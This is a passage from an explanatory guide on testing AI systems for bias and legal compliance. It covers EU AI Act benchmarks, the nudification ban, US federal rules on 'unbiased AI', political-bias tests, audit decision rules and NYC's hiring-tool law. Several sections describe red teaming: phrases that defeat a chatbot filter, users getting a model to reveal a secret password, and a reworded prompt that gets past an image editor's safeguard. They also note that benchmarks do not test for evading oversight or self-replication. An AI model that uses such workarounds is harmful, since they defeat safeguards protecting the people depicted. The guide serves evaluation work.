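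The limit also holds only if the developer recognises every failure. If the software that checks the outputs misses a fifth of the prohibited ones, the limit for 3,000 trials with no detected failures rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 contains a phrase that defeats the chatbot's filter half the time. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 20,000, and a test of 3,000 ordinary requests has an 86% chance of finding no failures. But anyone who learns the phrase can usually get a prohibited output in two or three attempts. Finding such phrases takes red teaming, because random sampling only estimates how often failures happen in ordinary use.

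### Scoring models against the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It bans some practices, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Much of its wording is too general to test directly. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical threshold.

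*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) is the best-known attempt to turn the EU AI Act into tests. It groups the Act's provisions under broad principles, such as robustness, transparency and non-discrimination, and translates each principle into measurable technical requirements. It then matches existing benchmarks to each requirement and reports the results for 12 language models.

For example, one robustness benchmark, the BoolQ Contrast Set, takes yes/no questions about a passage, rewords each slightly so that the correct answer changes, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. Another, LLM RuLES, gives the model a simple rule, such as keeping a password secret, and checks whether a user can get the model to break it.

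Now suppose a model keeps to its rules in 70% of the LLM RuLES conversations. This is decent evidence of how the model handles attacks of that kind. To conclude that someone has broken the Act, an evaluator would also need three things:

- **A system that the duty covers.** The robustness duty applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model that nobody has built into a product usually isn't one.
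- **A test of that whole system.** A filter around the model might block most of the attacks that succeeded in the benchmark.
- **A threshold.** Without a number in the Act, someone has to argue that 70% is or isn't appropriate for, say, a tool that ranks job applicants.

The COMPL-AI team found serious shortcomings in both the 12 models and the benchmarks. It also notes that developers might be able to show better compliance by giving regulators information they currently keep private. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a review of such tests, therefore overstates the result when it reports that none of the models was fully compliant with the Act.

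Some of the requirements had no usable benchmark. The review counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite but lists none for human agency, which concerns people's ability to oversee and overrule AI. A model could therefore score very highly throughout the suite without anyone having assessed oversight. This gap is unsurprising, because oversight depends on who is watching the system and what they have the power to stop. The suite also uses BBQ to test for bias, so the doubts about what BBQ accuracy measures apply to that part of the compliance score.

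Such a suite can still be very useful to a developer because its scores help find weaknesses, although they work badly as a percentage of legal compliance. For example, a model that reveals its password in most conversations would be a poor basis for a product that has to resist attack, and it is much cheaper to learn this before building the product.

### How much of the Act the benchmarks cover

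Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Part of the code concerns "systemic risks", such as people losing control of a very capable model. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether popular benchmarks test for these risks. It used a language model to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the list of capabilities and tendencies that the EU uses to describe the risks.

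Coverage was very uneven. Of the questions relevant to the list, on average 61.6% of those in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and about 7% concerned everything else. No question in the collection concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

These figures show how many questions cover each subject, not how good the questions are. They also depend on the judgement of the model that sorted the questions, although Prandi and colleagues validated it. Some capabilities have a count of zero, but specialist evaluators do test for them, usually by giving a model a long task on a computer, because a multiple-choice question is a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another machine.

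The study gives reason to discount a developer's statement that its model passed tens of thousands of questions relevant to the code, because nearly all of them may have concerned factual errors and reliability. Another 10,000 such questions would make the estimates of error and reliability more precise but add no evidence on loss of control. A table showing how many tests address each risk, including risks with no tests, would be much more informative than a total.

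### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

The ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent looks far easier to test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. It covers realistic material that shows an "identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or shows such a person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

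But a provider doesn't break the law merely because its system once produced such an image. Placing the system on the market is illegal if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. Otherwise, it is illegal only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

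| What the text asks | What a prompt test can show | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image realistic and intimate? | Nearly everything | A judgement in borderline cases |
| Did an identifiable person not consent? | Whether the system asked for proof of consent | The person's identity and their answer |
| Was this the intended purpose? | Very little | Advertising, design documents, the app's menus |
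| Was it foreseeable and reproducible? | How often it happens, and how simple the prompt was | Evidence of how people try to misuse such systems |
| Were the safeguards reasonable and adequate? | Whether they held up in the test | What measures exist, what comparable systems do, how the provider handles reports |

Suppose an evaluator tests a general photo editor on pictures of 300 adult volunteers. She asks it to undress each person, using ten different wordings, and it refuses all 3,000 requests. The 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate. But whether a request gets through probably depends much more on the wording than on whose photo it is, and she has tried only ten wordings. With *n* = 10, the exact formula gives a limit of 26%, so up to about a quarter of similar wordings could still work.

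She then tries an eleventh wording, which avoids the obvious keywords, and the editor produces a prohibited kind of image in 18 of 20 attempts. This is strong evidence that the outcome is reproducible and, if an ordinary user might think of that wording, good evidence that it was foreseeable. One prohibited image in 3,000 attempts that she could never reproduce would be much weaker evidence of both, although it would still show that the safeguard had failed once.

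Whether the safeguards were adequate remains open. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking foreseeable workarounds into account. The evaluator can gather evidence about the state of the art by running the same eleven wordings on other companies' editors. If all of them refuse, the provider will struggle to argue that its own filter was state of the art. If all of them fail, the provider has a stronger case but may still fall short, because its safeguards must also work. The evaluator can also report the eleventh wording to the provider and repeat the test a few weeks later to check directly whether it corrects misuse it knows about.

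Most of this is unnecessary for an app that advertises itself as a way to undress people in photos. The advert is good evidence of the app's purpose, and the provider can't defend the app by pointing to a filter that usually works. The main remaining question is consent. Under the preamble, a system built for such material should have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown.

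Deployers break this rule only if they use a system in order to make such material, and the preamble excludes accidental results. If an advertising agency asks for a beach scene with a well-known actress and the software returns a nude image of her, the agency hasn't broken this rule, though the provider may have. The same image would count against the agency if it had asked for it. Prompt logs from real use would help to distinguish these cases, but a laboratory test wouldn't.

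Testing can create legal problems of its own. With adult volunteers, evaluators can avoid these by getting explicit consent to the images the system might produce, but nobody can give such consent for child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming, but only where national law provides a defence, so evaluators should get legal clearance before attempting any test that might produce this material.

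The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, that may soon clarify some details of the ban. It also announced that the Commission had asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, whether they had properly assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop people from downloading illegal apps. Those questions are mostly about process, and the companies will have to answer them with records. Violations of the ban itself can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

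### US rules on politically "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers large language models that federal agencies buy and sets out two principles. *Truth-seeking* means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means a model should be nonpartisan, and developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

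Testers can check whether individual answers are true, at least where the facts are clear. They may not be able to tell from the answers whether a developer broke the ban on intentional encoding, because a model could lean left by design or because of its training text and give identical answers either way. Even a deliberate slant might be allowed if the user could see the instructions that produced it.

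The White House budget office explained what vendors have to show in a memo by its director. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

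A vendor could apparently supply all four without ever having tested its model for political bias. Under the memo, agencies that want more assurance may ask for the methods and results of such tests, for example those that use "prompt pairs" on political topics. They may also ask about hidden instructions, content filters and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. It also recognises that a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer.

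So under the memo, a vendor's paperwork matters more than its model's score. Agencies must write the contract so that they can terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation, which means a single slanted answer doesn't end the contract. A Department of Energy (2026) letter passed these instructions on to the department's buyers in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

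The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since moved further from judging outputs. Its draft contract clause from June 2026 used the term "unbiased AI principles", and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir criticised this and other parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops the term. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Every model gives some false answers, so a false answer is weak evidence that a contractor made no reasonable effort.

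But the government kept the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Contractors must also report any change that "materially increases" biased output within seven days. To detect such a change, they need to run the same large test before and after each update. Suppose 10 of 500 answers count as biased before an update and 15 of 500 after it. The rate has risen from 2% to 3%, but the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point if the two sets of answers are independent, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The clause also leaves open how large an increase must be to count as material.

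### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The test used around 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, with wordings that ranged from liberal to neutral to conservative, according to The Decoder. A version of GPT-5 then graded each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five faults that it looked for:

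- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- giving the model's own political opinions
- covering the different sides unequally
- refusing political questions without good reason

GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. It mostly stayed neutral on balanced or mildly slanted prompts but was less neutral on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts led to more biased responses than strongly conservative ones, though the difference seemed smaller than in the earlier models.

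OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If 1 response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. An agency that uses a model to answer questions about immigration policy should care about the rate among political responses.

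Anthropic's test works more like a name-swap test. It gives the model pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the help. For example, a model might write a rousing speech for a higher minimum wage but answer a request for a speech against it with a polite summary of the debate. Each response might look unobjectionable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. However, a model that was equally inflammatory for both sides might do well on a paired test and badly on OpenAI's.

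Both companies used their own models as graders, so a grader may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, like the polite summary in the minimum-wage example. Anthropic's stricter reading seems better, since a user who asked for a speech and didn't get one has received less help. But the disagreement shows that a model's score depends partly on how the grader interprets "even-handed".

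### Objections to the idea of neutrality

Paired political requests are rarely as closely matched as two identical CVs. People can reasonably expect equally good speeches for and against a higher minimum wage, but few would want equally confident essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, because the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. On such topics, equal treatment conflicts with truth-seeking, the executive order's other principle. Someone has to decide before the test begins which topics are matters of opinion, and that decision is often political.

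EPIC, a US privacy and civil liberties group, and its partners raised a related objection to GSA's draft clause. They argued that "ideological neutrality" was undefined, so the government could choose its own benchmarks and decide almost freely which models complied. They warned that this could push developers to adjust their models to suit the administration in power. The final clause removes most of the language they objected to, but the government keeps much of that discretion because it has the right to test for "other factors" of its own choosing.

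Another approach is to let users decide what counts as neutral. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors asked people how they perceived the answers of popular models. Users overwhelmingly saw some of the models as leaning left. Asking users avoids leaving the definition of neutrality to a company or a government, and it is a sensible way to find out whether people will trust a product. It is less useful for judging whether the answers are right. Some users would probably call a model biased for correctly stating who won the 2020 presidential election, and a developer who optimised for their approval would make the model less accurate.

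Hall and his co-authors also found that a small change to the instructions made many of the models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. This may be the most practical result for agencies. An agency, like an employer with a hiring model, would do better to run the prompt pairs itself, on the set-up its staff or the public will use, than to rely on a vendor's score for the standard version.

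## Writing the conclusion

Suppose an employer's screening software considers 400 applicants from group A and 400 from group B for the same job. It selects 200 from group A and 168 from group B, or 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio is 0.84. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.98. An evaluator could write this up in at least four ways:

| Kind of statement | Possible wording | What it needs besides the counts |
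|---|---|---|
| Observation | "From January to March, the screen selected 200 of 400 applicants in group A and 168 of 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.84." | Complete records, and clear definitions of "applicant" and "selected" |
| Generalisation | "For similar applicants, the screen's impact ratio is probably between 0.72 and 0.98." | Future applicants who resemble these 800, and a screen that stays the same |
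| Conformity statement | "Under the agreed decision rule, the result does not show that the screen meets the client's minimum ratio of 0.80." | A named requirement, and a decision rule fixed in advance |
| Legal conclusion | "The employer's use of the screen has an unlawful disparate impact on group B." | A protected group, proof that the screen caused the disparity, and evidence about business necessity and alternatives |

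The impact ratio among these 800 applicants was exactly 0.84, so the conclusion needs a confidence interval only when it makes a claim about how the screen treats such applicants in general. A contract that requires "an impact ratio of at least 0.80" should therefore specify whether it means the ratio among last quarter's applicants or the screen's long-run behaviour.

Evaluators should usually leave the legal conclusion to lawyers and courts, but they can help by listing the legal elements that their evidence bears on. For example, they could write, "This result is relevant to whether the screen causes a disparity. We did not examine whether its scores predict job performance."

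### Neutral wording

A small change in wording can turn an observation into a claim about cause. "The screen selected a smaller share of group B" describes the counts, but "the screen penalised group B" suggests that belonging to group B lowered people's chances, which the counts alone can't show. After a matched-input test, an evaluator can make a causal claim, such as that changing the name lowered the selection rate by two points.

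The conclusion should also state how the test defined each group. "Black applicants" could mean people who reported their race as Black, people whose race an analyst guessed from their surname and address, or invented people with Black-coded names. A result for one of these groups may not hold for the others.

The 2019 report on face recognition by NIST, the US standards agency, is a good model. NIST used the term "demographic differentials" for differences in error rates between groups. Like "disparity", the term implies nothing about cause or blame, but NIST still reported alarming results. Some algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others.

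A neutral term can also hide a serious problem from readers who don't know the term. Putting the numbers in the same sentence helps, for instance: "The software wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of photos in group B and 1 in 100,000 in group A." Most readers will then understand that the software performs worse on group B, without the evaluator calling it racist.

### Three kinds of report

Accountants and testing laboratories have spent decades working out how much to claim in a report. AI evaluators can borrow three of their formats, which differ in who makes the judgement.

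In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, an accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without giving an opinion. The main international standard is ISRS 4400, and US accountants have a similar one. Another accountant following the same steps should reach the same findings. A bias report of this kind might read: "We took all 800 applications in the employer's file, counted those marked 'advance' in each group and divided one group's selection rate by the other's. The result was 0.84."

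This format suits readers who can judge the procedures for themselves, such as a regulator or an employer's lawyer. It protects other readers only weakly, because the client helps choose the procedures. A client who suspects a problem in one job could agree only to a calculation that pools all its jobs, and the accountant's report would still be accurate.

A *statement of conformity* goes further and concludes that a result meets or fails a named requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that makes such a statement needs a decision rule that explains how it takes uncertainty into account. The standard doesn't oblige laboratories to make these statements. According to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, a report can give just the result and the specification,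 as long as it doesn't imply a pass or a fail. The customer then decides whether the result is good enough. Reporting this way is often the best choice for the four-fifths rule, which US agencies treat as a rule of thumb.

Laboratories must also keep opinions apart from results and statements of conformity. Separate guidance from UKAS (2022) requires that opinions rest on the results for the item tested, that only authorised staff issue them, and that the laboratory record their basis. In a bias report, "the ratio was 0.84" is a result, and "the gap probably comes from the question about career breaks" is an opinion. Putting the opinion in its own labelled section lets a reader reject it without doubting the result.

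To give an *assurance opinion*, an auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude, with a stated level of confidence, whether something meets set criteria. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, defines two levels. With *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "the employer calculated its impact ratios in accordance with the stated method". With *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the criteria were not met. A quick reader could easily mistake this for a positive opinion.

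Readers also need to check which claim the opinion covers. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that 0.84 is the correct ratio without giving any assurance that the screen is fair.

### Does 0.84 meet a limit of 0.80?

It depends on the decision rule. Here are three that an evaluator might use:

| Decision rule | Verdict on 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
|---|---|
| The screen meets the limit if the measured ratio is at least 0.80 | Meets |
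| The screen meets the limit only if the whole interval is above 0.80 | Not shown to meet |
| The screen fails only if the whole interval is below 0.80 | Not shown to fail |

The first rule, *simple acceptance*, ignores uncertainty when used on its own, and UKAS does not then accept it as a valid decision rule, because nobody knows how often it will be wrong. If the measured ratio were exactly 0.80, the true ratio would be about as likely to be below the limit as above it. With a measured ratio of 0.84 and this much uncertainty, the true ratio still has about a 26% chance of being below 0.80, assuming every value was equally plausible beforehand.

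A laboratory can use simple acceptance if it also limits the uncertainty. For instance, it could accept any ratio of at least 0.80, provided that the interval extends no more than about 0.05 on either side. The interval in the example extends more than twice that far, so the evaluator would have to collect more data before giving a verdict. At these selection rates, meeting this limit would require about 2,600 applicants in each group.

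The second rule uses a *guard band*, a safety margin between the limit and the results that count as a pass. Suppose a food must stay at or below 4.0 °C and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C, with 95% confidence. With a guard band, the food passes only if the thermometer shows 3.5 °C or less, so food that is too warm has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Requiring the whole interval for an impact ratio to be above 0.80 limits the risk of a wrong pass in the same way.

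The third rule instead gives the employer the benefit of the doubt. A regulator deciding whether to impose a fine might prefer it, while a company deciding whether to buy the screen might prefer the second rule. The choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse, so neither is more scientific.

Both strict rules can give odd results with small samples. Suppose each group has 40 applicants, and the screen selects 20 from group A and 10 from group B. The ratio is 0.50, but the upper end of the interval is 0.93, so the third rule does not count this as a failure. If the screen selects 20 from each group, the lower end is about 0.65, so the second rule does not count equal selection rates as a pass. An employer that wants to avoid failing therefore has a reason to keep the sample small under the third rule, but not under the second.

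Bias tests usually work better with a decision rule that has more than two outcomes. The evaluator could report "meets" if the whole interval is above 0.80, "does not meet" if it is all below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the screen selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A, the verdict would be "meets" if it selects at least 185 from group B, "does not meet" if it selects at most 135, and "inconclusive" for anything in between. If the measured ratio stayed at 0.84, the evaluator would need about 3,850 applicants in each group to report "meets".

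The difference between 50% and 42% is also statistically significant (*z* ≈ 2.27). This is consistent with all the verdicts, because the *z*-test checks only for a gap of any size. But the vendor could announce only that its screen meets the four-fifths rule, and a rejected applicant's lawyer only that the disparity is statistically significant. An evaluator can prevent some of this selective reporting by stating both facts together: "The screen selected a significantly smaller share of group B. The data do not settle whether the impact ratio is above or below 0.80."

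The evaluator and the client need to agree on the rule before they see the data. Otherwise the client can choose simple acceptance after seeing a result of 0.84. Many published standards set a limit without mentioning uncertainty. In those cases, UKAS tells laboratories to agree on the missing parts with the customer and write them into the contract.

Some results depend on a person's or a model's judgement as well as on measurement, as when an annotator or an LLM judge labels text as demeaning. Laboratories also rely on judgement when they report how a sample smells. In one of UKAS's examples, a laboratory may do so only if it kept the sample at a set temperature and the examiner achieved 99.5% reliability in that day's proficiency test. A bias evaluator could similarly report a verdict only if the judge had correctly labelled, say, 95% of the examples with known labels from each group.

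### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes bringing assurance opinions to AI. It defines a *criterion audit* as an independent, external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another normative framework. The auditor first breaks the requirements down into criteria, each of which must be specific enough for an unambiguous opinion.

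In the version that Lam and colleagues describe in most detail, the company tests its own system and submits the evidence. The auditor reviews the evidence and checks that it is genuine, for instance by watching the company rerun its bias calculation. The auditor then publishes which criteria the system met, along with an overall result and a formal opinion. Auditors can instead test the system themselves, which takes more work but makes it harder to approve a company's submission without scrutiny.

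Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for bias audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The criteria cover the calculation of impact ratios, the company's governance and how it assesses risks. For example, a company must justify which outcome it counts as a selection, and someone with real influence over the product must be accountable for the risk of bias.

Auditors are supposed to use the findings from each of these parts in the others. Suppose the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An impact ratio based on who appears anywhere in the results would miss the decision that matters, which is who reaches the first page. The auditor who learns this should tell the colleague checking the ratios, who can ask the company to measure it.

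None of the main criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. The company has to disclose its ratios and calculate statistical significance properly, so a tool with a ratio of 0.60 could apparently pass. That is reasonable for an audit against New York's law, which mainly requires disclosure and doesn't require a tool to pass anything. But a vendor who advertised that its tool had "passed a bias audit" would mislead most buyers.

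The main objection to such audits is that AI auditing lacks settled criteria. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules that someone else wrote. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Any list of fairness criteria is hard to defend as complete and neutral while experts disagree about how to define fairness, a disagreement Lam and colleagues acknowledge. Their criteria on governance and risk assessment also go beyond what the New York law explicitly requires, so another firm auditing the same tool could reasonably leave them out.

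Unsettled criteria make it easier for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues say that little or nothing currently prevents auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible, and that an auditor who voluntarily adopts stricter independence rules risks losing business. In the 0.84 example, a vendor would only need to find an auditor who uses simple acceptance, and that auditor could be honest.

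AI auditing also lacks an agreed set of verdicts. Financial auditors have four types of opinion, including a *disclaimer of opinion*, in which the auditor declines to reach a conclusion and explains why. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act end in "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Something like a disclaimer of opinion would be useful for bias audits. In the pymetrics data, for example, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. With a gap like that, an auditor might do better to withhold an opinion than to give a weak one.

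The framework's authors all work for BABL AI, which sells these audits, and they disclose that wider use of audits is in their business interest. They are nonetheless frank about the problems, and they are right to demand that auditors publish their criteria. Publication lets outsiders see what an audit left out, though it can't make poor criteria suitable. For now, criterion audits seem most trustworthy when a law or contract has already specified the calculation, and least so when an auditor offers an opinion that a system is "fair" or "unbiased" in general.

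### Reporting that a test found no disparity

Suppose a screen selects exactly half of the applicants in each group. An evaluator could accurately write "we found no disparity". But with only 40 applicants in each group, the data would be compatible with a true gap of up to about 22 percentage points in either direction. With 4,000 in each group, that limit would be about 2 points.

A better report gives the interval and explains what it rules out: "The screen selected 50% of each group. The data are compatible with a gap of up to 22 points in either direction, so this test could have missed a large disparity." A claim that the groups fare equally or almost equally well needs an equivalence test.

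The report should also list what the evaluator looked for. "We found no difference in selection rates between men and women for warehouse jobs" shows that nobody tested for racial or age disparities, or looked at office jobs. If the evaluator ran several tests and only one showed no disparity, the other results belong in the same paragraph.

### The case against "zero bias" claims

IntelliVision sold face recognition software that its parent company built into a home security system and a smart-home control panel. IntelliVision advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision of making claims that were false, misleading or unsupported by evidence (FTC, *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024).

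According to a statement by Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, the software's rates of false matches and missed matches differed substantially by race and sex. Ferguson also wrote that IntelliVision claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used 100,000. The company claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates in the world, but it was not among the top hundred algorithms that NIST had tested.

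Ferguson supported the charge about bias but declined to define the word. He thought unequal error rates were not necessarily the best definition, and that others might consider the developers' intentions or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so he argued that the company had to be able to support "all reasonable interpretations" of its claim. One reasonable interpretation was that the software had equal error rates, which it did not.

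On this reasoning, a vendor would find it almost impossible to support an unexplained claim that its hiring tool is "bias-free". A reasonable employer could take the claim to mean equal selection rates or equal error rates, and no useful tool can achieve both when base rates differ. Ferguson was writing about face recognition, and only for himself, so a court might not reach the same conclusion. A vendor can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim, such as "In a test on 2,000 CVs, swapping these names changed the selection rate by less than one percentage point."

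The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the claims, and IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. After receiving no public comments, the FTC approved the final order 5–0 and announced it on 14 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). Under the order, IntelliVision may not claim that its face recognition lacks bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. This means objective testing by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept.

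The FTC's *Decision and Order*, in the version proposed in December 2024, also requires IntelliVision to record each test's dates, methods and results, the number of images, the number of different people in them, and any available data on demographics and skin tone. The company must also keep any information that "contradicts" the results or calls them into question. This would be a good checklist for any bias report. Recording both numbers is particularly useful, because 10,000 photos of 50 people are much weaker evidence than 10,000 photos of 10,000 people.

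The order appears to be still in force. It runs for 20 years, and the FTC still described it as final in May 2026, although its page for *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* carries the label "Pending". The agency has reversed at least one AI settlement. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. But that case was about what users might do with a product, whereas IntelliVision's was about what the company had told its customers.

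The FTC still pursues unsupported claims of that kind. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as accurate for ordinary users. According to the FTC, Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model mainly on academic writing. This is the same mistake as testing a hiring model on IT workers' CVs and advertising the result to hospitals. In an August comment to the agency, Sayyed (2026) cited IntelliVision and Workado as examples of established law on deception. The FTC's decision that month to give up disparate-impact claims shouldn't affect such cases, because they depend on whether the company misled its customers, not whether its product discriminated.

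### What disclaimers can't fix

A vendor might advertise its tool as "independently certified bias-free" and add in small print that the result applies only to version 3.1 and the data used in the test. Most buyers won't read the small print, and those who do will find it contradicts the claim.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. According to DiResta, a company could avoid deceiving its users by disclosing this, but only if the disclosure was clear, conspicuous and enough to change what people expected. A line buried in the terms of service would not count. The proposal concerns AI outputs, not audit reports, but the same standard makes sense for both. A disclaimer hasn't worked if buyers who read it still believe the tool is unbiased everywhere.

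Moriarty (2026) questions the proposal's legal basis in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The proposal relies heavily on promises that companies supposedly make just by selling AI as a tool for solving problems, and the FTC once refused to treat pure silence about a product's risks as deception. This objection does little to help a vendor whose brochure says its product is "bias-free", because that is an explicit claim.

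A disclaimer can't make up for missing evidence. If a report concludes without enough evidence that a tool "complies with Title VII", adding "this is not legal advice" leaves the claim as unsupported as before. The evaluator should delete the conclusion or get the evidence for it. A long list of standard caveats can also hide the one that matters, such as "we tested no applicants over 50".

Limits are harder to miss when they are part of the finding. UKAS requires laboratory reports that contain opinions to state explicitly that they relate to the specific item tested. For an AI system, that means the version, instructions, settings and date. If a salesperson copies "On 4 May, version 3.1 with the employer's own prompt selected 50% of group A and 42% of group B" into a presentation, most of the limits will be copied too, but a footnote on the last page of the report would probably be left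 out.

UKAS also warns against using a test report as a substitute for product certification. Testing a sample from a factory doesn't show that the factory controls the quality of everything else it makes. Similarly, a good result for version 3.1 doesn't show that the vendor will check version 3.2 before releasing it. A buyer who cares about that needs to ask how the vendor tests its updates.

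## Required bias audits and conformity assessment

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain AI hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies that make such tools to issue a formal declaration that the tools conform to the Act.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | The employer | The provider |
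| Who does the checking | An independent auditor | Normally the provider itself |
| What they check | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Data, risk management, accuracy, records and human oversight |
| Minimum impact ratio | None | None |
| What the public sees | A table of ratios | A CE mark and an entry in an EU database |

### What New York's auditors have to calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details.

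The law leaves out many uses of AI in hiring. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score and an interview equal weight would apparently need no audit, even if the score often determines who gets the job.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the vendor may commission the audit, and auditors don't need the city's approval.

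For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. A group's scoring rate can differ a lot from the share of the group that gets an interview. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

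The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of its fictional examples of a proper audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to audit results, but notes that anti-discrimination laws still apply.

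The rule doesn't require confidence intervals either. In the same example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, so their ratio is 1.00. If one of the three had not scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

The city may soon have to revise its list of groups. The rule uses the racial and sex categories that employers must report to the EEOC each year, and the EEOC has voted to stop requiring those reports.

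### Pooled and invented data

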